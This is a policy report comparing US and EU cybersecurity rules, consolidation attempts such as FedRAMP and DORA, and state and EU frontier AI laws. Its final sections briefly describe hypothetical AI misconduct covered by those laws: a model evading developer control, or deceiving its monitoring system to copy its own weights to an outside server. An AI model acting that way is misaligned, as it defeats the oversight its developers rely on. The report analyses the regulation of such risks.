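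In practice, the exception would be hard to use. JD Supra's *CISA Posts Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Under CIRCIA* explains that the other agency's requirement must be similar in both content and timing, and that a firm must check each report even when an agreement exists. CISA did not intend to define "substantially similar" information in the final rule, but according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, it planned to publish a catalogue of its agreements. The terminal's operator could therefore look up whether the Coast Guard had an agreement with CISA, but not whether its own report would qualify.

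The operator's phone call on Monday is early enough for CISA but probably contains too little information. The Coast Guard could ask for all of CISA's details, but the call would then take much longer, and the operator might not know the answers. An SEC disclosure could come too late and contain too little technical detail. Requirements that are quick enough for emergencies or suitable for investors are therefore unlikely to be similar enough for CISA.

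Members of Congress and industry groups complained that CISA had set the threshold so high that few existing requirements, if any, would meet it. Representative Andrew Garbarino asked for "greater flexibility" in July 2024. The criticism is convincing if the aim is to reduce duplicate reports, since an exception that almost nobody can use would prevent very few of them. But a much lower threshold would leave CISA with reports that omit the attacker's methods, which are among the main things it wants to learn. The Congressional Research Service says that negotiating a separate agreement with each regulator could take years, whatever the threshold.

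TSA's proposed rule would have pipeline operators report to CISA itself, so the exception for reports to "another Federal agency" may not apply, even though the Congressional Research Service suggests that an agreement between TSA and CISA could let an operator satisfy both rules with one report. It might be simpler for CISA to keep the details from the first report and ask the operator only for what is missing. CIRCIA lets CISA decide the form of reports, so the agency could probably do this without new legislation. This would be the same arrangement as a core question set with supplements.

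CIRCIA also gives other regulators a reason to keep their own reporting duties. A government body may not regulate a firm using information obtained solely from the firm's report to CISA, unless that body expressly lets firms meet its own reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. If the Coast Guard abolished its requirement and relied on copies from CISA, it might learn about a dangerous terminal and be unable to use the report against the operator. It could move its reports to CISA's portal and still use them against operators, but only if it kept its own reporting requirement.

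How well the exception will work depends on a final rule that CISA has not yet published. The agency missed its October 2025 statutory deadline and then a May 2026 target. Commenters had objected to the number of firms covered and the lack of substantial steps towards harmonisation, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA postponed public meetings scheduled for spring 2026 when the department's funding lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part in June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

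CISA missed the September target too. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The National Cyber Director has said the rule fits existing requirements, but outsiders cannot check this yet. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October post by the law firm Wiley, said the extent of CISA's changes was unclear and still listed harmonisation among the issues to raise with the White House.

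### The case for keeping separate rules

A specialist regulator may require different information because it understands a danger that others don't. Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device malfunctions in a way that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This applies whether the cause was a hacker, a manufacturing fault or the user's mistake. An insulin pump that delivers the wrong dose is dangerous whatever the reason, and a rule about cyberattacks would cover only some of these cases. Owners of nuclear reactors likewise report incidents that affect safety or emergency preparedness, not only those that damage data.

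Agencies may also keep their own requirements to match international rules. The Coast Guard designed its requirements to fit the International Maritime Organization's cybersecurity framework because ships move between countries. A general American definition might bring a shipping company's requirements closer to its bank's but further from those of foreign ports. Making one agency responsible for everyone also carries a practical risk. CISA had resource problems in 2025 and 2026, and the Congressional Research Service warns that giving it more work without more resources could be worse than the present fragmentation.

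Specialist knowledge is essential, but it can inform a common rule through consultation. The login lockout is sensible for a bank employee's laptop but could be disastrous for a ship's controls, so a single rule requiring it for both would have been a mistake. Yet the Coast Guard itself had proposed the requirement, and it was operators who spotted the problem. The Coast Guard corrected it after CISA had changed its general security goals following similar comments.

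Another argument is that overlapping regulators insure the public against one regulator's mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), arguing that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose that each of three regulators has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous weakness at the terminal. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

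0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 percent.

Pipeline security before 2021 shows why it might be useful for more than one agency to regulate the same industry. TSA had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track which operators followed them. It issued mandatory directives after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline shut 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines for a week. A second regulator might have acted earlier, although there is no way to know.

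The calculation depends heavily on independence, which is a problem for anyone who wants a shared question set. Suppose that half of each regulator's mistakes come from a common cause, such as an important question missing from a list they all use. All three then miss the weakness at least 10 percent of the time. Adding the rare cases in which they all make separate mistakes gives:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10 percent.

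The second and third regulators now only halve the risk, whereas before they almost eliminated it. This is the strongest reason not to let every agency depend on one list. Agencies can reduce the danger by adding their own questions and judging the shared answers separately.

Separate paperwork doesn't guarantee independent checks, either. If the terminal sends nearly identical reports to three offices and nobody reads them closely, the public pays for three regulators without getting the extra protection. Each office may also assume that another is dealing with the problem. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accept that overlapping authority can have benefits and focus on managing it through tools such as formal agreements between agencies and joint rulemaking. Under that approach, the Coast Guard and TSA could each decide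 whether the terminal is safe but inspect it together and use the same network diagrams.

Industry groups also warn that if one agency collected detailed incident reports from everyone, a single break-in could expose them all. The Congressional Research Service replies that federal agencies have long held sensitive corporate information, and that a firm's cyber risk is the same whether or not it files a report. The second point is not very persuasive, because an unpatched weakness is more dangerous once an attacker has a document describing it, and CIRCIA reports must describe both the weaknesses exploited and the defences in place.

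The law's security standard also looks modest for such a collection. CISA must protect the reports at least as well as a "moderate" system under FIPS 199, the level for systems whose breach would cause serious but not severe harm. That may be adequate for one firm's report, but a collection covering pipelines, hospitals and banks could justify the "high" level. CISA can apply that level because the law sets only a minimum.

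But separate rules would not remove this danger. Once CIRCIA takes effect, other federal agencies must forward the incident reports they receive to CISA, so the central collection will exist even if every agency keeps its own requirement. The Coast Guard and other regulators will also hold copies, and an attacker who cannot get into CISA's system can try theirs.

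## What became of the attempts to consolidate requirements?

Regulators have good reasons to keep some requirements separate, but American agencies have tried for more than a decade to combine others. Their attempts include a questionnaire, a shared assessment, a pilot and several committees. Four outcomes are more useful for comparing such different efforts than the number of questions removed: whether agencies adopted each one, whether they accepted its results in place of their own, whether firms did less work, and whether anyone kept it up to date.

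### The bank regulators' own questionnaire

In June 2015, the banking agencies released the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The CRI Profile's designers measured the Profile's savings against this tool. A bank rated how risky its business was and then compared its defences with statements at five levels of maturity. Using the tool was voluntary.

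The agencies all put their names to one questionnaire, but they did not keep it current. CISA published its security goals in 2023, and NIST released a new version of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024. In FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement*, the agencies announced that they would not update the questionnaire to reflect either document and would remove it from their website on 31 August 2025.

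The FFIEC still considered the tool's basic controls sound, but the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *FFIEC CAT Sunset Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) calls the tool "inadequate" on its own. Both judgements can be correct, because a list of sound controls becomes inadequate once it leaves out newer ones.

When the tool was discontinued, CSBS told banks that regulators still expected a self-assessment and that they should start looking for a replacement immediately. A bank could keep the old tool and add others to it, but it would then have to maintain the combination itself.

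The FFIEC listed NIST's framework, CISA's goals, the CRI Profile and a set of controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security as possible resources, but endorsed none of them. It also expected CISA to publish goals for the financial sector later in 2024. The Treasury's voluntary goals, probably the result of that work, came out in 2026, after the FFIEC had retired the old tool. The National Credit Union Administration, an FFIEC member, kept supporting a separate toolbox for credit unions.

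Completing one of these tools does not replace an examination. FFIEC wrote that the tools "are not examination programs" and that examiners may ask about areas outside them. The old questionnaire was also a self-assessment, and no agency seems to have promised to accept it in place of its own review.

### How supervisors use the CRI Profile

The official position is that banks "may also consider" the Profile, which permits them to use it for self-assessment but doesn't commit any agency to asking fewer questions. The OCC has had its own work programme for cybersecurity examinations since 2023, organised around NIST's functions. A bank's Profile answers should be fairly easy to match to that programme, but the examiner still has to work through the programme.

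Trade associations have made larger claims, but mostly about how many questions the Profile contains, not which questions examiners stopped asking. The best public evidence on examinations comes from a March 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Regulatory Harm or Harmonization* (2025). Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, testified that these banks routinely receive over 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. Member firms reported that roughly 25 percent of the requests duplicated those of other agencies. Their security teams could spend as much as 70 percent of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners.

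By then the Profile had been available for more than six years, so it had clearly not ended duplicate requests. If a bank receives 175 to 200 requests and a quarter are duplicates, a shared question set that removed every duplicate would spare it about 44 to 50 and leave at least 130 to answer. That would be a worthwhile saving, but far less than the eight-to-one reduction that the Profile's supporters advertise.

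These numbers come from an industry group's survey of its own members, and Hogsett did not give the sample size. Her written statement doesn't mention the Profile, although she co-chairs the policy committee of the council that first released it. Perhaps the Profile made too little difference to mention. However, a witness asking Congress for relief has little reason to mention relief that banks already have, and much of her statement concerned incident reporting, which the Profile was not designed to replace.

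There is no public evidence that an agency has accepted a completed Profile instead of making its own assessment. Individual examiners may well use the answers to shorten their lists, but nobody has published figures on how often they do. The Profile's clear advantage over the regulators' tool is that the Cyber Risk Institute has continued to revise it and link new rules to it.

### The reciprocity pilot and the stalled forums

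In June 2024 the Office of the National Cyber Director was building a pilot to test whether regulators could accept each other's findings. Nick Leiserson, who led its harmonisation work, described the plan to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Nick Leiserson* (2024). Regulators would share a baseline for ordinary business systems and accept one proof that a company met it. Each could add requirements for risks specific to its sector.

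The argument for starting there is that a bank and a water plant use much the same email, laptops and login systems, even though their other equipment differs. If one regulator had already checked those systems, the next could spend its time on specialised equipment such as the water pumps.

The pilot was to finish in early 2025 and cover one subsector of critical infrastructure, which Leiserson did not name. He expected it to teach the office how to design reciprocity "from the ground up". That phrase sounds like it describes a subsector with few existing rules, where agencies should find it easier to agree than in banking. So even a successful pilot might have shown little about whether the OCC would accept the Federal Reserve's findings.

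The office does not appear to have published any results from the pilot. GAO asked the office about its harmonisation plans in September 2025 and June 2026 and got no answers, and GAO's review of federal efforts doesn't mention the pilot. The office may have finished it quietly or dropped it. The pilot produced nothing that other agencies or firms can use, but without a result it isn't evidence that reciprocity fails.

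Two efforts that might have supported it also stalled. One was the Cybersecurity Forum for Independent and Executive Branch Regulators, a voluntary group that the Federal Communications Commission relaunched in February 2022. Leiserson's office was working with the forum to harmonise some common controls. Commission officials told GAO that the forum had explored harmonisation informally but had not been active since late 2024.

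In April 2024, President Biden's memorandum on critical infrastructure gave the Department of Homeland Security a year to produce a harmonisation plan. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policies, and according to CISA officials the executive branch then paused work under the memorandum. GAO found the review still under way in June 2026, and by then the memorandum was no longer on the White House website.

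A permanent council has not necessarily done better. Congress created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council through CIRCIA, and the council's work informed the department's 2023 report. The report made eight recommendations, including its model definition, but by May 2026 the department had not reported what became of them.

Even if all this work had continued, it might have been hard to show that firms benefited. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Streamlining the Federal Cybersecurity Regulatory Process* (2024), David Hinchman of GAO warned that the national cybersecurity strategy had no outcome measures. Without them, the government could have counted meetings held and rules reviewed but not known whether companies had less paperwork.

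### A bill that would advise regulators

Senator Gary Peters told the same hearing that federal regulators had issued 48 cybersecurity rules in four years and that one bank could answer to 16 oversight bodies. He proposed legislation, because only Congress can require independent agencies to take part. The committee approved a version of his bill in 2024, but Congress did not enact it. In May 2025, he and Senator James Lankford introduced another, the *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act of 2025*.

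The bill would create a committee of regulators, chaired by the National Cyber Director. Within a year the committee would have to write a common set of minimum requirements, with additional ones for particular sectors, much like a core question set with supplements. The bill's definition of a cybersecurity requirement includes examinations and binding guidance, so the committee could consider examiners' questions as well as written rules.

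An agency would have to consult the committee before making or amending a requirement, and the committee would issue an advisory report on how well the draft fitted the common framework. The committee could also recommend changes to existing rules, but no agency would have to make them. The bill would not alter any agency's powers outside a pilot.

The pilot is the most useful part of the proposal, because it would let agencies waive existing requirements without the usual rulemaking procedure. A firm that followed the pilot's requirements would count as complying with the ones waived. Three to five agencies would take part, with three to six requirements in total, at least two of which would have to apply to the same firm. But any agency or firm could refuse to join. Even the maximum of six requirements would be about 5 percent of the 117 regulations that GAO counted.

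Even with the duty to consult limited to new and amended rules, regulators would bring the committee about one rule a month at the pace Peters described. But the 117 existing regulations would stay as they were until somebody amended them.

The process would also be slow. The bill allows a year for the framework, 90 days to start the pilot and a year for the first report on it. After the pilot and report were complete, the White House budget office would have up to a year to issue guidance to all agencies. This adds up to about three and a quarter years if the pilot takes no more than one year, but the bill allows the pilot to run for up to seven. The law firm Wiley's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* calls the process promising but complex.

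Wiley's earlier alert, *Calls for Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Ramp Up in Congress White House*, argued that the bill "artfully" avoided constitutional problems by making the pilot voluntary and requiring agencies only to consult. These limits also make the bill weak, because an agency that disliked the common framework could consult the committee, read its report and proceed with its own rule.

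By February 2026 the new bill had not moved beyond the Senate committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone other than Peters, who did not run for re-election, will have to reintroduce it.

### The 2026 strategy and what followed

The White House published a new national cyber strategy in March 2026. One of its six pillars is to streamline regulation, reduce compliance burdens and better align regulators with industry. GAO noted in July that the administration had not released any plan for carrying it out, so it was unclear what the National Cyber Director or any other agency was supposed to do.

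The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, had a more detailed proposal. Its paper *The National Cyber Strategy* objects that regulators each write their own requirements, and proposes that they choose from a single shared set instead. Each agency would first map its requirements to NIST's framework. The National Cyber Director and the budget office would then decide through rulemaking which requirements to keep, and agencies would rewrite their existing rules to match.

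BSA's proposal would change far more than the Streamlining Act, because it covers existing rules and stops agencies from writing their own. BSA would rely on a memorandum from the budget office to make agencies comply. But a memorandum can't change a statute, so an agency whose law requires something missing from the menu would have to keep its own rule or wait for an addition. BSA would allow additions through a public process, which might solve the problem if the process were quick.

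No implementation plan seems to have appeared between July and early December. The main activity concerned incident reporting, but the CIRCIA rule was still under review in November, and CISA's new voluntary form did not change any existing requirement, according to MeriTalk.

The administration then replaced the official responsible for coordinating the strategy, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It announced his departure on 19 November, after a series of technology outages and criticism of its response to AI tools that can carry out cyberattacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, will be acting director.

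Kirsten Davies has a mixed record on shared assessments. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that she has consolidated the Pentagon's software purchases, but also suspended third-party security assessments of defence contractors that were due to begin on 10 November and ordered a review of the programme. The suspension saves contractors work for now, but it also means fewer independent findings that another agency could accept.

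### Federal agencies share assessments of cloud services

The US government has had more success when it is the customer. In 2011 the White House budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, for companies that sell cloud computing to federal agencies. Previously, a company selling the same service to ten departments could face ten security assessments.

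Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor tests a company's cloud service against controls from a common NIST catalogue. More controls apply to systems whose failure would do more harm. One agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the company's documents.

Agencies adopted FedRAMP widely but not completely. GAO surveyed 24 large agencies in 2019 and found that their authorisations under the programme had risen from 390 to 926 in two years. Fifteen of the agencies still used some cloud services outside the programme, which they were not supposed to do.

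In 2022 Congress wrote FedRAMP into law and told agencies to presume that a cloud service's existing assessment was adequate. An agency can still add requirements if it demonstrates a need, and each agency decides for itself whether to use the service. This is probably as much reciprocity as most regulators would accept, and it still spares the company most of the repeated testing.

NIST revised its control catalogue in September 2020, but FedRAMP took until May 2023 to publish matching requirements. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster authorisation process that relies more on automated checks. Companies had long complained about the cost and delay of getting a first authorisation, so the programme may save work for a company with ten federal customers but add work for a company with only one.

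FedRAMP is also an easier case than bank supervision because every agency is buying a service, follows the same federal security law and uses the same NIST catalogue. The Coast Guard and the SEC have much less in common when they regulate an oil company.

### Europe's common rules for finance

The European Union went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to about twenty types of financial firm since January 2025. DORA is an EU regulation, so it binds firms directly in every member state. It sets common requirements for managing technology risk, testing systems, reporting incidents and overseeing suppliers.

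If several national authorities supervise a firm, DORA also requires its member state to designate one to receive reports of major technology incidents. That authority passes the details to the others that need them. When DORA took effect, the European Banking Authority withdrew its separate guidelines on reporting major payment incidents, a rare case of a regulator giving up its own version for a common one.

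DORA also includes some reciprocity. The largest or most important firms must have testers imitate a real attacker on their live systems, normally every three years. After a test, the authority gives the firm an attestation so that authorities in other countries can recognise the test, which means a bank operating in five countries should not need five tests.

It is unclear whether DORA has reduced firms' work overall. A bank with a payments business has one fewer reporting regime to follow, but DORA requires every firm to keep a detailed register of its technology contracts. A bank that already met strict national rules may have less to do, while a small firm that had few earlier requirements almost certainly has more.

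The common rules also do not extend beyond financial regulation. If thieves steal customers' records from a bank in Paris, the bank may have to report the theft to its financial supervisor under DORA and to the data protection authority under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The two laws set different deadlines and thresholds for reporting.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under DORA, the GDPR and several other laws. The bank could submit its information once, and the system would send it to the right authorities. The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR's deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting notification to breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. Apart from such changes, each law would keep its own test for what a firm must report, so the proposal would reduce the number of submissions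 much more than the number of decisions the bank's lawyers have to make.

### Does consolidation last longer when a law requires it?

| Attempt | Basis | Began | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Executive policy, then law from 2022 | 2011 | In use |
| Cybersecurity Assessment Tool | Agreement among bank regulators | 2015 | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| CRI Profile | Industry agreement | 2018 | In use |
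| 36-hour incident rule for banks | Joint binding rule of three agencies | 2021 | In force |
| Regulators' forum | Voluntary group | Relaunched in 2022 | Inactive since late 2024 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting Council | Law | 2022 | No public progress report since 2023 |
| Infrastructure memorandum | Presidential directive | 2024 | Under review in June 2026 |
| DORA | Law | 2025 | In force |

A law isn't necessary for consolidation. FedRAMP operated for eleven years before Congress legislated, and the CRI Profile has no legal force. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC wrote their 36-hour rule without Congress telling them to harmonise. Hogsett, who criticised most other reporting requirements, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the bank regulators' rules "work well in practice", and credited close collaboration with industry.

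A law is not enough to consolidate requirements either. Congress gave the reporting council no power to change them, and CISA missed Congress's deadline for the CIRCIA rule.

The best evidence that legislation helps comes from the change of administration in 2025. Work under the presidential memorandum stopped, and the reciprocity pilot has no known result. The CIRCIA rule was late, but CISA kept working on it because Congress had required it. Officials can drop a project ordered by a predecessor much more easily than one required by statute.

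What a law requires seems to matter as much as whether one exists. DORA designates an authority to receive a firm's reports, and FedRAMP's statute specifies how agencies should treat an existing assessment. The reporting council can only make recommendations, and the committee in the Streamlining Act would have much the same limit outside its pilot. On this evidence, passing that bill would probably keep the discussions going through another change of president, but it might not reduce the number of questions a bank has to answer.

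Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. Legislatures may also act mainly where agencies and firms already broadly agree, and that agreement could be what makes a scheme last. DORA has applied for less than two years, while the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool lasted ten, so it is too early to call the European law more durable. The Commission must review DORA by January 2028, which will be an early test of whether the law can be kept up to date.

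## What do the rules for frontier AI developers already ask in common?

Three American states have passed laws for frontier AI developers since September 2025, and most of the wording is the same. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a list of bills from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 will both take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on frontier AI developers since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

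Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three state laws use "the same core regulatory template", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork". Both groups of lawyers are partly right, because the laws' definitions match almost word for word but their deadlines, audits and receiving authorities differ.

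| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵, with exceptions |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published from 2028 | Sent to the AI Office |
| Outside checks | Developer describes any it uses | Same | Annual audit from 2028 | External evaluators for most new models |
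| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Separate EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |

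### Who has to comply

The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for later training would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would apply. The wording is less clear on whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the operations that developer used.

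A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have all the duties. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue would break California's law if it hid a serious incident, but the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53.

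The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that the EU's AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. This makes the European test more flexible, since the regulator can correct cases where computing power is a poor guide to danger, but it also makes it harder for developers to predict their duties before they start training.

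New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California's law has neither limit. The difference hardly matters for a company that sells its model nationwide.

The thresholds may diverge. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates, aligned with federal definitions where that suits the law's purpose. New York's new office can make rules itself and consider additional reporting requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some provisions still differ markedly from California's.

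### Frameworks and risk assessments

All four regimes require a frontier safety framework, the developer's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing the gravest risks of its models. The states list the same ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the role of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.)

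A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" these topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. METR concludes that New York requires a more detailed document, whereas Gluck thinks the choice of verb may make no practical difference. A developer can avoid the question by writing one framework detailed enough for New York and publishing it everywhere.

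The state laws largely let the developer decide what its policy says. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards but must then follow them, and a large developer that doesn't can face a penalty. This makes published promises legally binding, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can put these in the model's system card, a technical report that most leading developers already publish. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any particular test. Illinois also requires the published summaries to be machine-readable,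 which would make developers easier to compare.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reporting among the extra duties for the most advanced models. The Act describes these duties only briefly. Independent experts drafted a more detailed guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led its safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

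The Code is more demanding than the state laws in several ways. A signatory must send its framework to the AI Office and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Before putting a new model on the European market, it must also send the office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risks. Its security must be able to stop at least insiders and non-state attackers, such as criminals, from stealing the model's weights. Insiders include the model itself, in case it tries to copy its weights elsewhere. The state laws only require a framework to describe the developer's security practices and set no minimum standard for them.

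The public may still learn more from the American documents. A signatory has to publish a summary of its European framework only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, while the states require developers to publish their frameworks with limited redactions.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four elements in all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary schemes it examined: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. This agreement is useful for anyone designing shared questions, but it is weak evidence that the four elements are sufficient, because the states copied from one another and, according to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. CSIS also observes that the stricter state bills failed and those closer to industry practice became law.

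### Audits, whistleblowers and penalties

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of the four regimes to require an annual audit. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

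METR describes this as a procedural audit because the auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its policy, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a lax policy could pass. The audit covers only the part of the law on frameworks and transparency, not the separate part on incident reporting. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, but the state receives a redacted copy of the report.

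The Code's external evaluators instead test the model's risks, normally for each new frontier model and at least every six months for a developer's most capable ones. METR notes an exception for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. An Illinois audit report and a European evaluation would therefore be poor substitutes for each other, even though a crosswalk might list both under "third-party assessment".

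Legislators have not agreed on whether to require third-party reviews. CSIS reports that California and New York both considered mandating them but dropped the requirement before the final text. Illinois kept its requirement, and the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. New York's Act has no such section, but the state's general employment law protects some whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblowing directive protects European employees, and signatories of the Code commit not to retaliate.

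The penalties differ much more than the duties. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to 3 percent of that, or $600 million, which is 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. State penalties are per violation, so they could add up, but a company of that size might fear the publicity of a state lawsuit more than the fine.

### Catastrophic and systemic risk

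A *catastrophic* risk under the state laws has to meet two tests. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
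- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU AI Act uses the term *systemic risk* for risks from the most capable models that could significantly affect the European market, including through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that could spread widely as other companies use the model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. METR lists four risks that every signatory to the EU's code of practice must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

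Cyberattacks show how much the definitions differ. Suppose criminals use a model to find a weakness in a power grid, plan the attack themselves and direct the model at every step. Sixty people die in the blackout. The European category of cyber offence covers this risk. The state definition probably does not, because the criminals oversaw the model throughout and it never escaped their control. If the model had carried out the same attack alone, the state definition would apply.

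The single-incident condition also excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. If criminals used a model in 10,000 unrelated frauds costing $200,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Harm from harmful manipulation also tends to build up gradually, which may be one reason it appears only in the European list.

Systemic risks would include most catastrophic risks and many others. CSIS similarly finds that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. A developer could therefore reuse much of its European risk assessment in America, but an assessment written for a US state would leave gaps in Europe.

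### Who has to know about stolen weights?

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer confirms that an outsider has copied the weights of its most capable model. Nobody has been hurt yet. The developer sells the model in all three states and in Europe, has signed the Code, is listed on a stock exchange and has a contract with the US Defense Department.

| Recipient | Must the developer report the theft? | Deadline |
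|---|---|---|
| California | No | None |
| New York | No | None |
| Illinois | No | None |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Saturday 6 March |
| Investors, through the SEC | Only if the theft is material | Four business days after deciding that it is |
| Defense Department | Only if it affects protected defence information or certain systems and services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |

The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents". Their definitions include accessing or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A theft that has not yet injured or killed anyone does not qualify, however valuable or dangerous the model is.

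The other parts of the definition don't cover the theft. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The stolen weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the laws count intangible property, but a human stole them, so the model did none of the three things listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage either. Another part covers loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or injury.

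Even the emergency rule does not cover the theft. A developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the thief threatened to use the model against hospitals, the danger would be imminent, but on a literal reading there would still be no critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule would not apply. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, but these laws would not require it.

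However, if the model itself tricked the monitoring system and copied its weights to an outside server, the developer would probably have to tell all three states. The last part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Yet a human thief would take the same weights and might have clearer plans for using them.

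Legislators may have added the injury condition to avoid large numbers of minor reports, since "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder. They could have avoided those reports by requiring one only when somebody copies or alters the weights. SB 53's findings describe timely reports as essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a stolen frontier model is one such risk.

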